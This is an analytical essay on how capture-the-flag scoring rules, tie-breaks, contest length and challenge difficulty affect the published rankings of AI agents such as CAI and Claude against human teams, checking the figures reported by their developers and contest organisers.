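The simplest rule gives every challenge the same number of points, so teams are ranked by how many flags they capture. Contests commonly give harder challenges more points. Hacking-Lab's *Flag Scoring System* describes a static mode in which each challenge's difficulty level sets its points. A challenge that turns out to be much easier than the organisers expected keeps its high value.

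The Dragos OT CTF 2025, a 48-hour contest about industrial control systems, appears to have used fixed points. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, CAI's score stayed at 18,900 for more than a day after its last solve, while human teams went on solving challenges. Under score decay, those later solves would probably have lowered CAI's score. CAI solved a 400-point challenge in less than seven minutes because the flag was in the program as readable text and a search for the word "flag" found it. A challenge it never solved was worth 1,000 points.

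With score decay, the players' results set the value of each challenge. CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, part of the documentation for a widely used contest platform, gives this formula:

value = initial + ((minimum − initial) ÷ decay²) × solves²

Here "initial" is the starting value, "solves" is the number of teams that have solved the challenge, and "decay" is the number of solves at which the value reaches the minimum. CTFd rounds the result up to a whole number and uses the minimum if the formula gives a lower value.

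If the initial value is 500, the minimum 100 and the decay 50, the fraction is −400 ÷ 2,500 = −0.16 and the challenge is worth 500 − 0.16 × solves² points.

| Solves | Value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 496 |
| 25 | 400 |
| 40 | 244 |
| 50 or more | 100 |

The first 25 solves lower the challenge's value by 100 points, and the next 25 lower it by another 300. CTFd chose this curve so that valuable challenges lose few points at first.

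Each drop in a challenge's value applies to every team that has solved it, including the earliest. A team among the first five to solve a challenge ends up with 100 points for it if 50 teams eventually solve it, so its score can fall while the team is inactive.

Suppose an agent solves 12 easy challenges, each with at least 50 solves. A human team solves only two of those, plus three hard challenges with five solves each.

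- Agent: 12 × 100 = 1,200 points
- Human team: 3 × 496 + 2 × 100 = 1,688 points

The agent has more than twice as many flags as the human team but finishes behind it, and would need five more easy flags to overtake it. If every challenge were worth the same, the agent would be far ahead. A reader therefore can't infer which team ranked higher from flag counts alone, or vice versa.

Other contests use different curves. rCTF's *Scoring providers*, the documentation for another contest platform, lists six algorithms that use the number of solves, the timing of the event or both. SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula*, from a 2026 contest, also starts each challenge at 500 points and stops at 100, but subtracts a flat 10 points for each additional solve. A challenge with five solves is worth 460 points there and 496 in the CTFd example, while one with 25 solves is worth 260 and 400 respectively. The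 flat rule is therefore harsher on an agent that is good at medium challenges but captures no hard flags.

### When many agents solve the same challenges

Score decay also makes a team's score depend on who else entered. Suppose that, under the same CTFd settings, 20 human teams have each solved the same ten fairly easy challenges, which are now worth 436 points each. One of these teams, A, has solved nothing else and has 4,360 points. Team B has solved six hard challenges, each solved by five teams, and has 2,976 points.

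Then 25 agents enter, and each solves the same ten challenges as team A. Each of those challenges now has 45 solves and is worth 176 points. Team A drops to 1,760 points while team B stays on 2,976, so team B overtakes team A although neither has solved any more challenges.

The agents also lower each other's scores. If only one had entered, the ten challenges it solved would have been worth 430 points each, and its total of 4,300 would have put it well ahead of team B. With 25 agents entered, the same agent with the same ten solves has 1,760 points and is well behind.

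This effect is strongest when challenges are still worth more than the minimum. In a contest with thousands of teams, human solves alone may push the easy challenges down to the minimum, and extra agents then make no difference. The effect also depends on how the organisers enter the agents. On CTFd, solves by a hidden team don't change what a challenge is worth to anyone else, so organisers could use a hidden account to test an agent without disturbing the human contest.

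### Bonuses and ties

Some contests give extra points to the first team that solves a challenge, which players call "first blood". The developers of rCTF refuse to add this feature, arguing in *Things we will not implement* that such bonuses reward time zone, team size and being available when the contest opens, as well as technical skill. All three favour an AI entry, which can start at any hour and attempt every challenge at once if its developer pays for enough copies. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that at AI vs. Humans, CAI solved a challenge called ThreeKeys four minutes before the next team, M53, so a first-solve bonus would have given CAI extra points.

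Speed usually matters for ties even when there is no bonus for it. Hack The Box's *What is a CTF?*, the company's guide to its contest platform, explains that the team that finishes first wins a tie, so the time of each team's final solve decides the order. A team that finds 18 flags in an hour and its 19th the next day loses to a team that works slowly but finds its 19th on the first evening.

According to the same page, the scoring system stops teams from holding back flags they have already found. Under a rule like CTFd's, points alone would not do this, because early and late solvers of a challenge end up with the same number of points for it, but the tie-break gives teams a reason to submit promptly.

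Other platforms use different tie-breaks. Cyber Skyline's *scoring and ranking* breaks ties by accuracy, then by the time of the last correct attempt. An agent that submits guesses could lose places under that rule, and language models do tend to guess. The developer of imperturbable told Petrov and Volkov about adjusting its prompts to stop the model from guessing flags from their likely meaning.

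In the Dragos contest, CAI and two human teams, Adamastor and TugaPwners, all finished on 18,900 points, behind three teams with 19,900. CAI reached its total after 20.3 hours, when the teams it tied with were still thousands of points short. Under Hack The Box's tie-break it would have come fourth, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it came sixth. Either the contest broke ties differently or one of the published figures is wrong.

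Ties are common at the top of a scoreboard when the challenges are too easy for the best teams. CTFtime lists a July 2025 contest with 231 teams in which at least the first 11 tied at 3,700 points. The tie-break alone put the first team in the top 0.4%, with 48 rating points, and the eleventh in the top 4.8%, with about 26. Help Net Security reports that at one recurring contest the number of teams that solved every challenge rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The challenges also changed over those years, so the increase doesn't show how much the teams improved. But in 2026 the order of the first 15 places no longer depended on which teams could solve more challenges.

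### The rule at the two Hack The Box contests

Hack The Box's guide describes a single scoring rule for its contest platform. Each challenge starts with base points and bonus points, 300 and 700 in the guide's example, and loses points as more participants solve it. There is no extra reward for the first solve, although the guide's introduction mentions one. The guide describes scoring in general, without a formula, and doesn't give the specific rules of AI vs. Humans or Cyber Apocalypse.

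The scores from Cyber Apocalypse suggest that challenge values fell very little there, if at all. On CTFtime, players listed nine of the challenges at between 950 and 1,000 points. CAI earned 19,275 points from 20 challenges, an average of 964 each, which is close to the listed values. Its 30 flags averaged only 643 points each because some challenges had more than one flag.

The timing suggests the same thing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI had 19,275 points when they stopped it after three hours, and that score also fits its final position of 859th. Unless they quoted the final score for both times, CAI's score didn't fall over the following days, while other teams were still solving the same challenges.

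At AI vs. Humans, CAI earned 15,900 points for 19 flags, or about 837 each. Decay from a starting value of 1,000 could produce that average, but so could fixed values based on difficulty. The choice of rule doesn't affect the ranks of the best AI entries, because the 19 teams with all 20 flags would be ahead of them either way. The AI entries with 19 flags all missed the same challenge, so they had the same number of points.

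The agents had equal scores, so early solvers did not keep the higher value a challenge had when they solved it. If they had, the faster agents would have scored more points than the slower ones.

### A tie 14 places wide

In Petrov and Volkov's table, CAI is 20th and imperturbable is 33rd. Both had the same points, so every team between them must have too. The next AI entry, in 34th place, had solved 18 challenges. The tie therefore ran from 20th to 33rd, and speed alone determined the order of those 14 teams.

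| Place in the tie band | Top x% of 403 registered | Top x% of 158 active |
|---|---|---|
| First (20th, CAI) | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Middle (between 26th and 27th) | 6.6 | 16.8 |
| Last (33rd, imperturbable) | 8.2 | 20.9 |

Twentieth was also the last place in the top 5% of registered teams, so Palisade's headline result depended on the tie-break. If CAI had finished one place lower, the best AI team would still have been in the top 5%, but only because the next team was also an AI entry. If the fastest AI team had been the slowest team in the band, with the same flags, the headline would have been "top 9%". According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, CAI also won the prize for the best AI result because it found its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team.

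Nineteen teams had more points than any AI entry, so greater speed alone could not have taken an AI entry above 20th. A 20th flag, even in the last minute of the contest, would have moved imperturbable from 33rd to 20th, the same place it could have reached at best through speed alone. Finding that flag early could have raised an entry much higher. CAI was in sixth place during its three hours of play, and its developers blame the missing flag for its later drop to 20th. If it had found the flag before they stopped it, it would probably have finished about sixth, in the top 3.8% of active teams instead of the top 12.7%.

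Further down the scoreboard, one more solve corresponded to roughly eight places. Cyagent came 34th with 18 solves and Project S1ngularity came 65th with 14, a gap of 31 places for four solves. Among 158 active teams, eight places is about five percentage points.

### What half an hour cost Claude

Claude started AI vs. Humans, a 48-hour contest, 32 minutes late because its researcher was moving house, and it came 30th. Anthropic shifted Claude's solve times to match an on-time start and estimated that, with the same 19 flags, it would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. On that estimate, and using Anthropic's count of 161 teams, a delay of about 1% of the contest moved Claude from the top 13.7% to the top 18.6%.

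Anthropic's estimate of 22nd place doesn't quite fit Palisade's scoreboard, where the best AI came 20th. Claude would also have come 20th there if it had overtaken every other AI team. Anthropic may have used a slightly different ranking, with 21 teams ahead of the best AI instead of 19. That would fit its statement that about 14% of participating human teams, or roughly 21, solved the challenge that Claude missed. The late start therefore lowered Claude's rank by eight places by Anthropic's count and ten by Palisade's.

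The published times are also hard to reconcile. If CAI finished 30 minutes before the next AI team, Claude finished at least 30 minutes after CAI. But if a 32-minute improvement would have put Claude ahead of CAI, the gap was less than 32 minutes. Given Palisade's ranks, all the teams from 21st to 30th would then have found their last flags within about two minutes of each other. That is unlikely, so at least one of the figures is probably approximate.

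Among tied teams, the effect of half an hour on rank depends on how many of them finish during it. CAI finished half an hour before the next AI team but ranked only one place higher, because no human team finished between them. Claude's delay of about the same length let at least eight teams pass it. If 19 flags had been a rare score, the delay might not have lowered Claude's rank.

### One more solve at Cyber Apocalypse

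At a larger contest, one solve can move a team many more places but change its percentile less. CTFtime lists a team that came 795th at Cyber Apocalypse with 20,375 points. CAI came 859th with 19,275, which is 64 places and 1,100 points lower, or about 17 points per place. Teams below CAI were closer together. Another team on CTFtime came 1,067th with 16,475 points, so the gap from CAI was 13 or 14 points per place.

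CAI earned an average of 964 points for each challenge it solved. If the teams were spread evenly between these three scores, one solve more or less would have had these effects:

| CAI's result | Estimated rank | Top x% of 8,129 registered | Top x% of 3,994 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more solve | 803rd | 9.9 | 20.1 |
| Actual result | 859th | 10.6 | 21.5 |
| One fewer solve | 931st | 11.5 | 23.3 |

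A solve was worth between 56 and 72 places here, compared with about eight at AI vs. Humans, but it changed CAI's percentile rank among active teams by less than two percentage points. One more solve would probably have made Palisade's "top 10%" claim literally true.

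## How event length and timing change the rank

Most of the ranks cited so far come from final scoreboards. Some AI teams ranked much higher partway through the same contests. CAI was 22nd at Cyber Apocalypse after three hours and 859th after five days. Claude was 4th at the Airbnb contest after an hour and 39th at the end. A developer can truthfully quote either rank, but they support very different claims.

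### Why agents lead early

An agent can start the moment a contest opens, and its developer can run many copies at once. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude on different challenges at AI vs. Humans, and suggests that one copy for each of the 20 challenges might have been even faster. A five-person team can work on about five challenges at a time, so it may not reach some of the easy ones for hours. An agent with enough copies tries every challenge near the start and finds most of its flags then, which leaves only the challenges it has already failed.

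Early rankings also favor teams that start on time. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) lists a team in the Dragos industrial contest that had no points after the first hour and finished ninth. According to CTFtime, Cyber Apocalypse opened at 13:00 UTC on a Friday. Many players in Europe and the Americas were presumably at work or school then, and had the weekend to catch up.

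Suppose an agent solves 13 challenges in the first hour, two more later on the first day, and then no more. A human team solves one challenge every 2.5 hours throughout the contest.

| Scoreboard read after | Agent | Human team | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 | 0 | Agent |
| 24 hours | 15 | 9 | Agent |
| 37.5 hours | 15 | 15 | Agent, if speed breaks the tie |
| 40 hours | 15 | 16 | Human team |
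| 48 hours | 15 | 19 | Human team |

The agent wins a 24-hour contest and loses a 48-hour one with the same 15 solves. An agent that stops at S solves loses a contest of T hours to every team that averages T ÷ (S + 1) hours or less per solve. With 15 solves, that limit is 1.5 hours in a 24-hour contest, 3 hours in a 48-hour contest, and 7.5 hours in a five-day contest. A much larger share of the field can keep up the five-day pace.

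Human teams slow down during a contest because they sleep and because the remaining challenges are harder. In the Dragos contest, the top five human teams averaged 1,351 points an hour over the first seven hours and 245 an hour after that.

The best human teams can also match an agent's speed at the start. Ignoring Claude's late start, Claude and the fastest human team were level for about the first 17 minutes of AI vs. Humans. Petrov and Volkov were surprised and asked some of the human players how they had kept up. The players credited years of experience with the standard techniques.

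Human teams may also be getting faster. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* compares three years of a contest for company security teams. The median solve came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. The challenges and competitors also changed, so the comparison is rough. If the human team in the example sped up in the same proportion, it would solve a challenge about every 80 minutes and also win the 24-hour contest, 18 to 15.

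### Claude stalls at the Airbnb contest

The agent's figures in the example come from Airbnb's contest for technology companies, which had 30 challenges and ran from 24 to 26 June 2025. Claude solved 13 challenges within 60 minutes and was 4th of about 180 teams, in the top 2%. Over the next two days it solved two more and dropped to 39th, in the top 22%.

Claude's fall in rank is evidence about its ability, since it had two more days to work on 17 unsolved challenges and found only two flags. Anthropic doesn't give the other teams' scores over time, so it isn't clear whether they passed Claude on the first evening or in the last few hours.

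Agents may also work less well late in a long contest, even though they don't need sleep. A model can hold only a limited amount of text in its working memory, so Anthropic's researchers had Claude write a summary of its progress to a file whenever it neared the limit. This generally worked, but during an eight-hour network-defence qualifier, Claude eventually stopped defending the network and began writing philosophical notes about it, including the line "Non-access defines perfect defense". Anthropic still doesn't fully understand why.

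### CAI stops at Cyber Apocalypse

CAI's fall at Cyber Apocalypse was much larger than Claude's but is much weaker evidence about the agent. CAI had 19,275 points when its developers switched it off after three hours, and it dropped 837 places while it wasn't playing. By CTFtime's start and end times, the contest lasted 120 hours, so CAI played for 2.5% of it. A later paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instead compares the three hours with "72 available".

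The rest of the field scored heavily in the other 97.5% of the event. CTFtime lists the team in 567th place with 24,875 points and the team in 112th with 49,175. Its rating formula puts the winner's score at about 57,000, three times CAI's final score.

To stay in 22nd place, CAI would have needed more than the 49,175 points scored by the team in 112th. At its average of 964 points per challenge, it would have had to solve at least 32 of its 42 remaining challenges. Its early pace of 20 challenges in three hours would have been enough to finish all 42 the same evening, but an early pace may not last. Claude's early pace at Airbnb would have cleared that contest's board in less than three hours, which it did not do. Nobody knows how many more challenges CAI would have solved, but running it for longer would hardly have lowered its rank, so 859th is best read as the lowest it would have placed.

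The developers also stopped CAI after three hours at AI vs. Humans. That decision probably hurt its result less, because no other AI team solved the one challenge it had left, even though the contest ran for another 45 hours.

### CAI stalls and then stops at Dragos

The Dragos contest lasted 48 hours, from 29 to 31 October 2025, and CAI's developers ran their agent for the first 24. It started slowly for an AI team, because several short opening challenges needed help from a person. After two hours it had 2,900 points, while the Australian team Gr1dGuardi4ns had 7,300. It then solved 14 challenges between the first and seventh hours and took the lead. These are the scores of the six teams that finished highest, before deductions for hints:

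| Team | 1 hour | 7 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gr1dGuardi4ns | 2,100 | 8,700 | 18,900 | 19,900 | 1st |
| hxteam | 1,300 | 8,100 | 11,500 | 19,900 | 2nd |
| OTóż.to | 2,900 | 8,700 | 14,700 | 19,900 | 3rd |
| Adamastor | 2,900 | 10,900 | 16,300 | 18,900 | 4th |
| TugaPwners | 2,100 | 10,900 | 12,900 | 18,900 | 5th |
| CAI | 2,100 | 11,700 | 18,900 | 18,900 | 6th |

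CAI was first at hours 7 and 8, but Gr1dGuardi4ns had overtaken it by hour 10. At hour 24, only Gr1dGuardi4ns had at least as many points as CAI, so CAI would have come first or second in a 24-hour contest. hxteam was 7,400 points behind CAI then, but it solved ten more challenges on the second day and finished second.

CAI's score stopped rising at hour 20.3, nearly four hours before the pause, so the pause probably didn't cause its sixth-place finish. By then it had two challenges left. Nobody solved "Kiddy Tags – 1", and only the top three teams solved "Moot Force", which CAI had tried in several ways, with some human help, and failed to solve.

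The two teams just above CAI had also solved 32 challenges. According to Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year*, the organiser's account of the contest, each hint on the harder challenges deducted one point, and both teams finished with exactly 18,900. CAI's developers had it take every available hint, and they report its score as 18,900 before deductions. Its official score was therefore probably a few points lower, which would explain why it came sixth although it had reached 18,900 first.

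Three of the five teams ahead of CAI had solved a challenge that it couldn't, and the other two had probably lost fewer points to hints. The pause affected CAI's rank only if CAI would have solved Moot Force on the second day after failing on the first.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the 24-hour limit as part of the experiment's design, but they also attribute the pause to diminishing returns and a judgement that the remaining challenges were beyond the agent. Other developers who report pausing an agent may also have done so because it seemed stuck. Readers can check for a stall by comparing the time of the last solve with the time the agent stopped trying, if the developer publishes both.

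An entry that runs to the end avoids this problem. Orange and Wu report that their system ran for all 24 hours of BearcatCTF and decided for itself when to abandon a dead end. Its 20th place therefore reflects a full run, unlike CAI's 859th.

### A late entry at Pointer Overflow

Pointer Overflow ran for nine weeks, from 14 September to 16 November 2025. CTFtime lists it as a beginners' contest with 80 challenges, released in weekly batches of ten, and gives no rating points for events longer than five days. CAI's developers entered it on 4 November, day 51. CAI solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours and 58 in total, in about 24 hours of running time spread over 60 hours. It reached 14th place out of 635 teams and finished 21st. The drop was small, probably because most teams had scored most of their points before CAI entered.

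Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues project that CAI would have reached the maximum of 16,000 points in about 80 hours, compared with the 31 to 54 days that the leading human teams took. This comparison is unfair to the human teams. If the organisers kept to their schedule, they released the last ten challenges around 2 November, so nobody could have finished before then. The top three teams all reached the maximum within a minute of each other on 5 November, which suggests that they were waiting for one last challenge to become available, rather than that they needed seven weeks to solve them all. CAI didn't have to wait, because all 80 challenges were probably open when it entered.

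The projection for CAI is also too optimistic. CAI had 11,500 points after 60 hours, an average of 192 an hour. At that rate, the remaining 4,500 points would take about 23 more hours, for a total close to the projected 80 hours. But CAI scored 8,700 points in the first 30 hours and only 2,800 in the next 30. At the slower rate, it would have needed about 108 hours in total.

Even that projection assumes CAI could have solved all 22 challenges it had left. A similar projection after 8.5 hours would have shown it finishing the remaining 36 challenges in another seven hours, but it solved 14 of them in roughly 15 hours of running time.

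### Agents slow down against each other too

After Pointer Overflow, CAI's developers improved its ability to recover from errors and keep track of its work over long sessions. They then ran it for 43 hours at NeuroGrid, the November 2025 contest where AI teams had their own ranking. CAI led from the sixth hour and finished first of 155 AI teams, with 41 of 45 flags.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit these changes with preventing the slowdown they saw in rival agents. One rival agent, run by a competitor called 0ca, went from 834 points an hour in the first 12 hours to 163 in the last 24. They give only an average for CAI, 787 points an hour, but their other figures show that it slowed down too. It had 20,842 points after six hours, or about 3,470 an hour. It added 13,075 over the remaining 37 hours of running time, or about 350 an hour, which is about a tenth of its earlier pace.

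They also write that human teams needed more than 24 hours to reach a score that CAI reached in 64 minutes, and conclude that CAI was 20 times faster. But elsewhere in the paper they identify the competitor that took more than 24 hours as 0ca, whose entry was an AI agent, so the figure seems to compare two AI teams.

Agents can also stop without being stuck or switched off. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes watching for agents that had stopped and encouraging them to try new approaches when they gave up. The entry came fifth with 38 flags. On a scoreboard, an unwatched agent that gives up early could look the same as one that has reached its limit.

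### Peak ranks and final ranks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that across its five 2025 contests CAI "maintained a remarkable 99.04% mean percentile", meaning that on average it was ahead of 99% of teams. That average uses the best rank CAI held at any point in each contest. Their paper also lists the final ranks, so readers can calculate the average from those too.

| Contest | Teams | Peak rank | Top x% | Final rank | Top x% |
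|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 163 | 6th | 3.7 | 21st | 12.9 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22nd | 0.3 | 859th | 10.6 |
| Dragos | about 1,200 | 1st | 0.1 | 6th | 0.5 |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14th | 2.2 | 21st | 3.3 |
| NeuroGrid (AI teams only) | 155 | 1st | 0.6 | 1st | 0.6 |
| Average | | | 1.4 | | 5.6 |

With these field sizes, the peak ranks put CAI ahead of 98.6% of teams on average. That is slightly below the published figure, and counting the roughly 400 teams that registered for AI vs. Humans would close most of the gap. The final ranks put CAI ahead of 94.4%. Leaving out NeuroGrid, where CAI was ranked only against other AI teams, lowers this to 93.2%, and also counting only active teams at Cyber Apocalypse lowers it to about 90%.

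CAI's average of 90% or more is still a strong record for an agent whose developers often switched it off early. But it was ahead of 99% of teams only for a few hours at some of the contests.

Reporting a peak rank also favors any team, because a team's best rank during a contest can't be worse than its final rank. At Dragos, Gr1dGuardi4ns was well ahead of the other eventual leaders after two hours. One of the two Portuguese teams, Adamastor or TugaPwners, had passed it by hour five, and CAI led at hour seven, so at least three teams could probably claim a peak of first place. In their conclusion, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list "Rank 1 at Dragos OT and Neurogrid" without adding that CAI finished sixth at Dragos. At NeuroGrid, the best AI team solved 32 of 36 challenges, while the best human-only team solved all 36, according to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity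 Performance Benchmark Report*.

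## Easy and hard challenges: where AI agents stop

Claude in the Airbnb contest and CAI in the Dragos contest both solved most of their challenges early, then made little progress on the rest. How soon an agent stalls depends on how many of the challenges are hard for it, which the organisers decide. An agent can therefore beat a human team when most of the challenges are easy but lose to the same team when more of them are hard.

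### Why one skill number may not be enough

The logistic model is a standard way to describe who solves what. It gives every team a skill and every challenge a difficulty, both on the same scale, and the chance that a team solves a challenge is

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − skill)).

A team whose skill equals a challenge's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the team's skill is one unit above the difficulty and to 95% if it is three units above. Skill minus difficulty equals the natural logarithm of chance ÷ (1 − chance).

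In this model, a team with more skill than another has the better chance on every challenge, and its lead in skill units is the same whether the challenge is easy or hard. Real teams may not behave like that. Suppose an agent and a human team have these chances:

| Challenge | Agent | Human team | Agent's lead in skill units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.70 | +2.1 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
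| Hard | 0.05 | 0.35 | −2.3 |

The lead should be the same in every row, but it changes sign, so no single skill number for each team fits these chances. Which of the two is "better" depends on the board. Here are the expected solves on two boards of 30 challenges:

| Board | Agent | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easy, 8 medium, 2 hard | 19 + 4 + 0.1 = 23.1 | 14 + 4 + 0.7 = 18.7 |
| 6 easy, 8 medium, 16 hard | 5.7 + 4 + 0.8 = 10.5 | 4.2 + 4 + 5.6 = 13.8 |

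Each easy challenge adds 0.25 solves to the agent's expected lead, and each hard one subtracts 0.30. The agent's expected lead is therefore positive on any board with more than six easy challenges for every five hard ones.

Point values can reverse this, as they did in the score-decay example. Include Security reports that the hardest challenges at BSidesSF are worth up to ten times as many points as the easiest. If hard challenges on the first board were worth 1,000 points and easy ones 100, the agent would, on average, gain 500 points on the human team from the easy challenges and lose 600 on the two hard ones.

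Two numbers per team would fit the example much better than one, with the second measuring how steeply the team's chances fall as challenges get harder. The agent's chances fall about four times as steeply as the human team's. Even two numbers would assume that people and agents find the same challenges hard. Tang and colleagues could examine this assumption directly by giving four autonomous agents the same new challenges as the human teams at a live contest.

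### How Palisade set the difficulty of AI vs. Humans

For AI vs. Humans, Palisade aimed for a board on which React&Plan would solve about half the challenges. This target makes sense in the logistic model, because a board measures an agent's skill poorly if the agent solves almost all or almost none of it. But such a board works only for agents about as skilled as React&Plan.

React&Plan solved 14 of the 20 challenges, which may have been partly luck. An agent with an even chance on each challenge would solve 14 or more about 6% of the time, and 19 or more about once in 50,000 attempts at the full set. The agents that solved 19 or more were therefore clearly better than React&Plan, but the challenges were too easy to measure how much better.

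Petrov and Volkov also helped the AI teams by using only offline challenges from two categories. At Cyber Apocalypse, which had no such limit, Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 8% of the challenges, compared with 95% in the restricted contest, and React&Plan solved 3%, compared with 70%.

Remote machines explain only part of that drop. About two-thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges needed them, which left about 21 that Palisade's agents could attempt. Even if all their solves came from those 21, Claude Code solved only about 24% of them and React&Plan about 10%. Those challenges must have been harder for the agents than the ones at AI vs. Humans, either because they were more difficult overall or because they came from other categories. The top-5% result at AI vs. Humans therefore came from a set of challenges that left out much of what a normal contest includes.

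### The challenge no AI team solved

Every AI team at AI vs. Humans failed on the same challenge. According to Anthropic, it was also the hardest for people. Only about 21 human teams (14%) solved it, and 19 of those solved all 20 challenges.

It is fairer to compare the AI teams with human teams that solved at least 19 challenges than with the average human team, because most of the AI teams did much better than average on the other challenges. Compared with the average human team, their failure isn't surprising, since eight teams with a 14% chance of success each would all fail 30% of the time.

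Of the 28 or 29 human teams that solved at least 19 challenges, 19 solved every challenge and nine or ten shared the 14-place tie with the AI entries. About two-thirds of these human teams solved the hardest challenge, but none of the four or five AI entries with 19 solves did. If each of those AI entries had a two-thirds chance of solving it and their results were independent, they would all fail about 1% of the time or less.

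The AI teams' results were not independent, though. Palisade's entry and imperturbable both used Claude Code, and FCT was almost certainly Anthropic's own Claude, so several of these failures may be one failure repeated. CAI also stopped after three hours. The result is some, but not strong, evidence that this challenge was harder for agents than for equally successful people.

Hack The Box offers two guesses at the cause and says it has confirmed neither. One is that players had to extract information from a running program, which agents could not do because they read code without executing it. This is wrong for at least some entrants, since Claude Code can run commands, but a weaker version could still be right. At NeuroGrid, 0ca suspected that agents struggled with binary exploitation because the output of a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, used up too much of the model's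 working memory.

The other guess is that solvers had to put the program's scrambled instructions back in order. This would suit a reverse-engineering challenge and explain why so few people solved it. But Hack The Box doesn't name the challenge or show that it contained scrambled code.

The simplest explanation for agents' difficulty with this challenge is that it was the hardest on the board, since people solved it less often than any other. Later in the same article, Hack The Box writes that the only obstacle was "the format of the data, not the intellectual difficulty of the challenge", and suggests that agents able to read images would do better. If format were the only obstacle, people should have found the challenge fairly easy. The passage also says that agents had no trouble with web exploitation, which wasn't part of this contest. There isn't enough information to say what else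 made the challenge difficult for agents.

### NeuroGrid: people with agents against people without

NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box ran from 20 to 23 November 2025, is a much larger comparison. It had 36 challenges in nine categories and four difficulty levels. Hack The Box counted 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

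The average solve rate on Very Easy challenges was 42.6% for AI-assisted teams and 19.1% for human-only teams. On Easy challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. Hack The Box puts the AI-assisted teams' advantage at 2.40 times on Very Easy challenges, 3.89 times on Medium and 2.97 times on Hard. By category, the advantage ranged from 1.68 times in forensics to 5.15 times in secure coding.

Among better teams, the advantage was smaller in solve rates but larger in speed. The team counts below come from applying each percentage to the totals of 120 and 958 teams.

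| Group | AI-assisted teams | Human-only teams | Solve-rate ratio | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 958 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 30 | 240 | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 12 | 96 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 6 | 48 | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The best human-only team solved 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, but there were eight times as many human-only teams, so they had more chances to include an exceptional one.

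#### What the ratios measure

Hack The Box calculates these solve-rate ratios by dividing the AI rate by the human rate for each challenge and then averaging the results. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human-only teams manage 50% and 1%. The two ratios are 1.2 and 5, which average 3.1. But the AI-assisted teams' average solve rate is 32.5%, only 1.3 times the human-only teams' 25.5%. The effect is smaller in the real data, at least for Very Easy challenges, where dividing the average rates gives 2.23 instead of 2.40.

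Hack The Box describes the drop from 3.89 on Medium challenges to 2.97 on Hard ones as a "difficulty ceiling". Much of that drop comes from challenges that no AI team solved. 0ca names three: the binary exploitation challenges Gemsmith and Mantra, and the blockchain challenge The Bank That Breathed Numbers. The best human team solved all three.

0ca's lists include nine Medium challenges, one of which no AI team solved, and eight Hard ones, two of which no AI team solved. If Hack The Box counted each unsolved challenge as a ratio of zero, the solved ones averaged about 4.4 on Medium and 4.0 on Hard. In that case, AI teams kept most of their advantage on the Hard challenges they could solve.

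The difficulty labels were also a poor guide to which challenges one agent could solve. 0ca's entry solved a Hard coding challenge with a free model in its first phase, but never solved MirrorPort, an Easy web challenge that other AI teams solved. 0ca was short of money and time, and tried OpenAI's GPT-5.1 coding model only on the last day. The entry then solved two more Hard challenges and two Medium ones. Some of its earlier failures were therefore due to the limited budget and the choice of model.

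A ratio has less room to grow when the human solve rate is already high, so the fall from 3.2 to 1.69 doesn't necessarily mean that AI helps strong teams less. In the logistic model, the AI side's lead on Very Easy challenges (42.6% against 19.1%) is about 1.1 skill units. The same lead over people who solve 60% of their challenges would give the AI side a solve rate of about 82%, a ratio of only 1.4.

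The top-5% figure also depends on only about six AI-assisted teams, so one more solve on a challenge changes that group's solve rate by about 17 percentage points.

Hack The Box also didn't assign teams to the two sides at random. The AI track offered $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams, according to 0ca, and it probably attracted people who had already built an agent. Many of the human-only teams may have been casual players. People also supervised the AI teams, and 0ca solved five challenges by working interactively with a model. The 3.2 figure therefore compares people who brought agents with people who didn't, and some of the difference may be due to the people rather than the agents.

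#### Is "27% against 16%" the same figure as 1.69?

Hack The Box's headline claim is that AI-assisted teams had a "70% higher" solve rate, 27% against 16%. The ratio of those rates is 1.69, the same ratio it reports for the top 5%, so it appears to have reported one figure under two labels.

The percentages can't be averages for the top 5%. 0ca came fifth among the AI teams with about 30 of the 36 challenges, so the best six must have averaged far more than 27%. The report's cover instead links the 70% to teams that completed a challenge, and the numbers support that reading. If 27% and 16% are averages for teams with at least one solve, the averages for all teams that attempted a challenge are 19.6% and 7.4%. Using the published rates for the two easier levels and assuming about nine challenges per level, the two harder levels together must then have averaged about 7.8% and 2.2%. The ratio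 between those averages is about 3.5, which falls between the published ratios of 3.89 and 2.97.

So these are probably two separate results that happen to match. Because of rounding, the true ratio behind "27% against 16%" could be from 1.61 to 1.77. The two also aren't directly comparable, since one divides averages and the other averages ratios. The advantage among teams with at least one solve would be about 2.0 if calculated the same way as the 3.2.

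### Hard contests in 2026

Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier in April 2025, but those results are now a poor guide to what the best models can do. An agent can overtake people without matching them on hard challenges. In the example with 16 hard challenges, the agent would tie with the human team if its chance of solving each hard one rose from 0.05 to 0.26, still well below the team's 0.35, because it does so much better on the easy ones.

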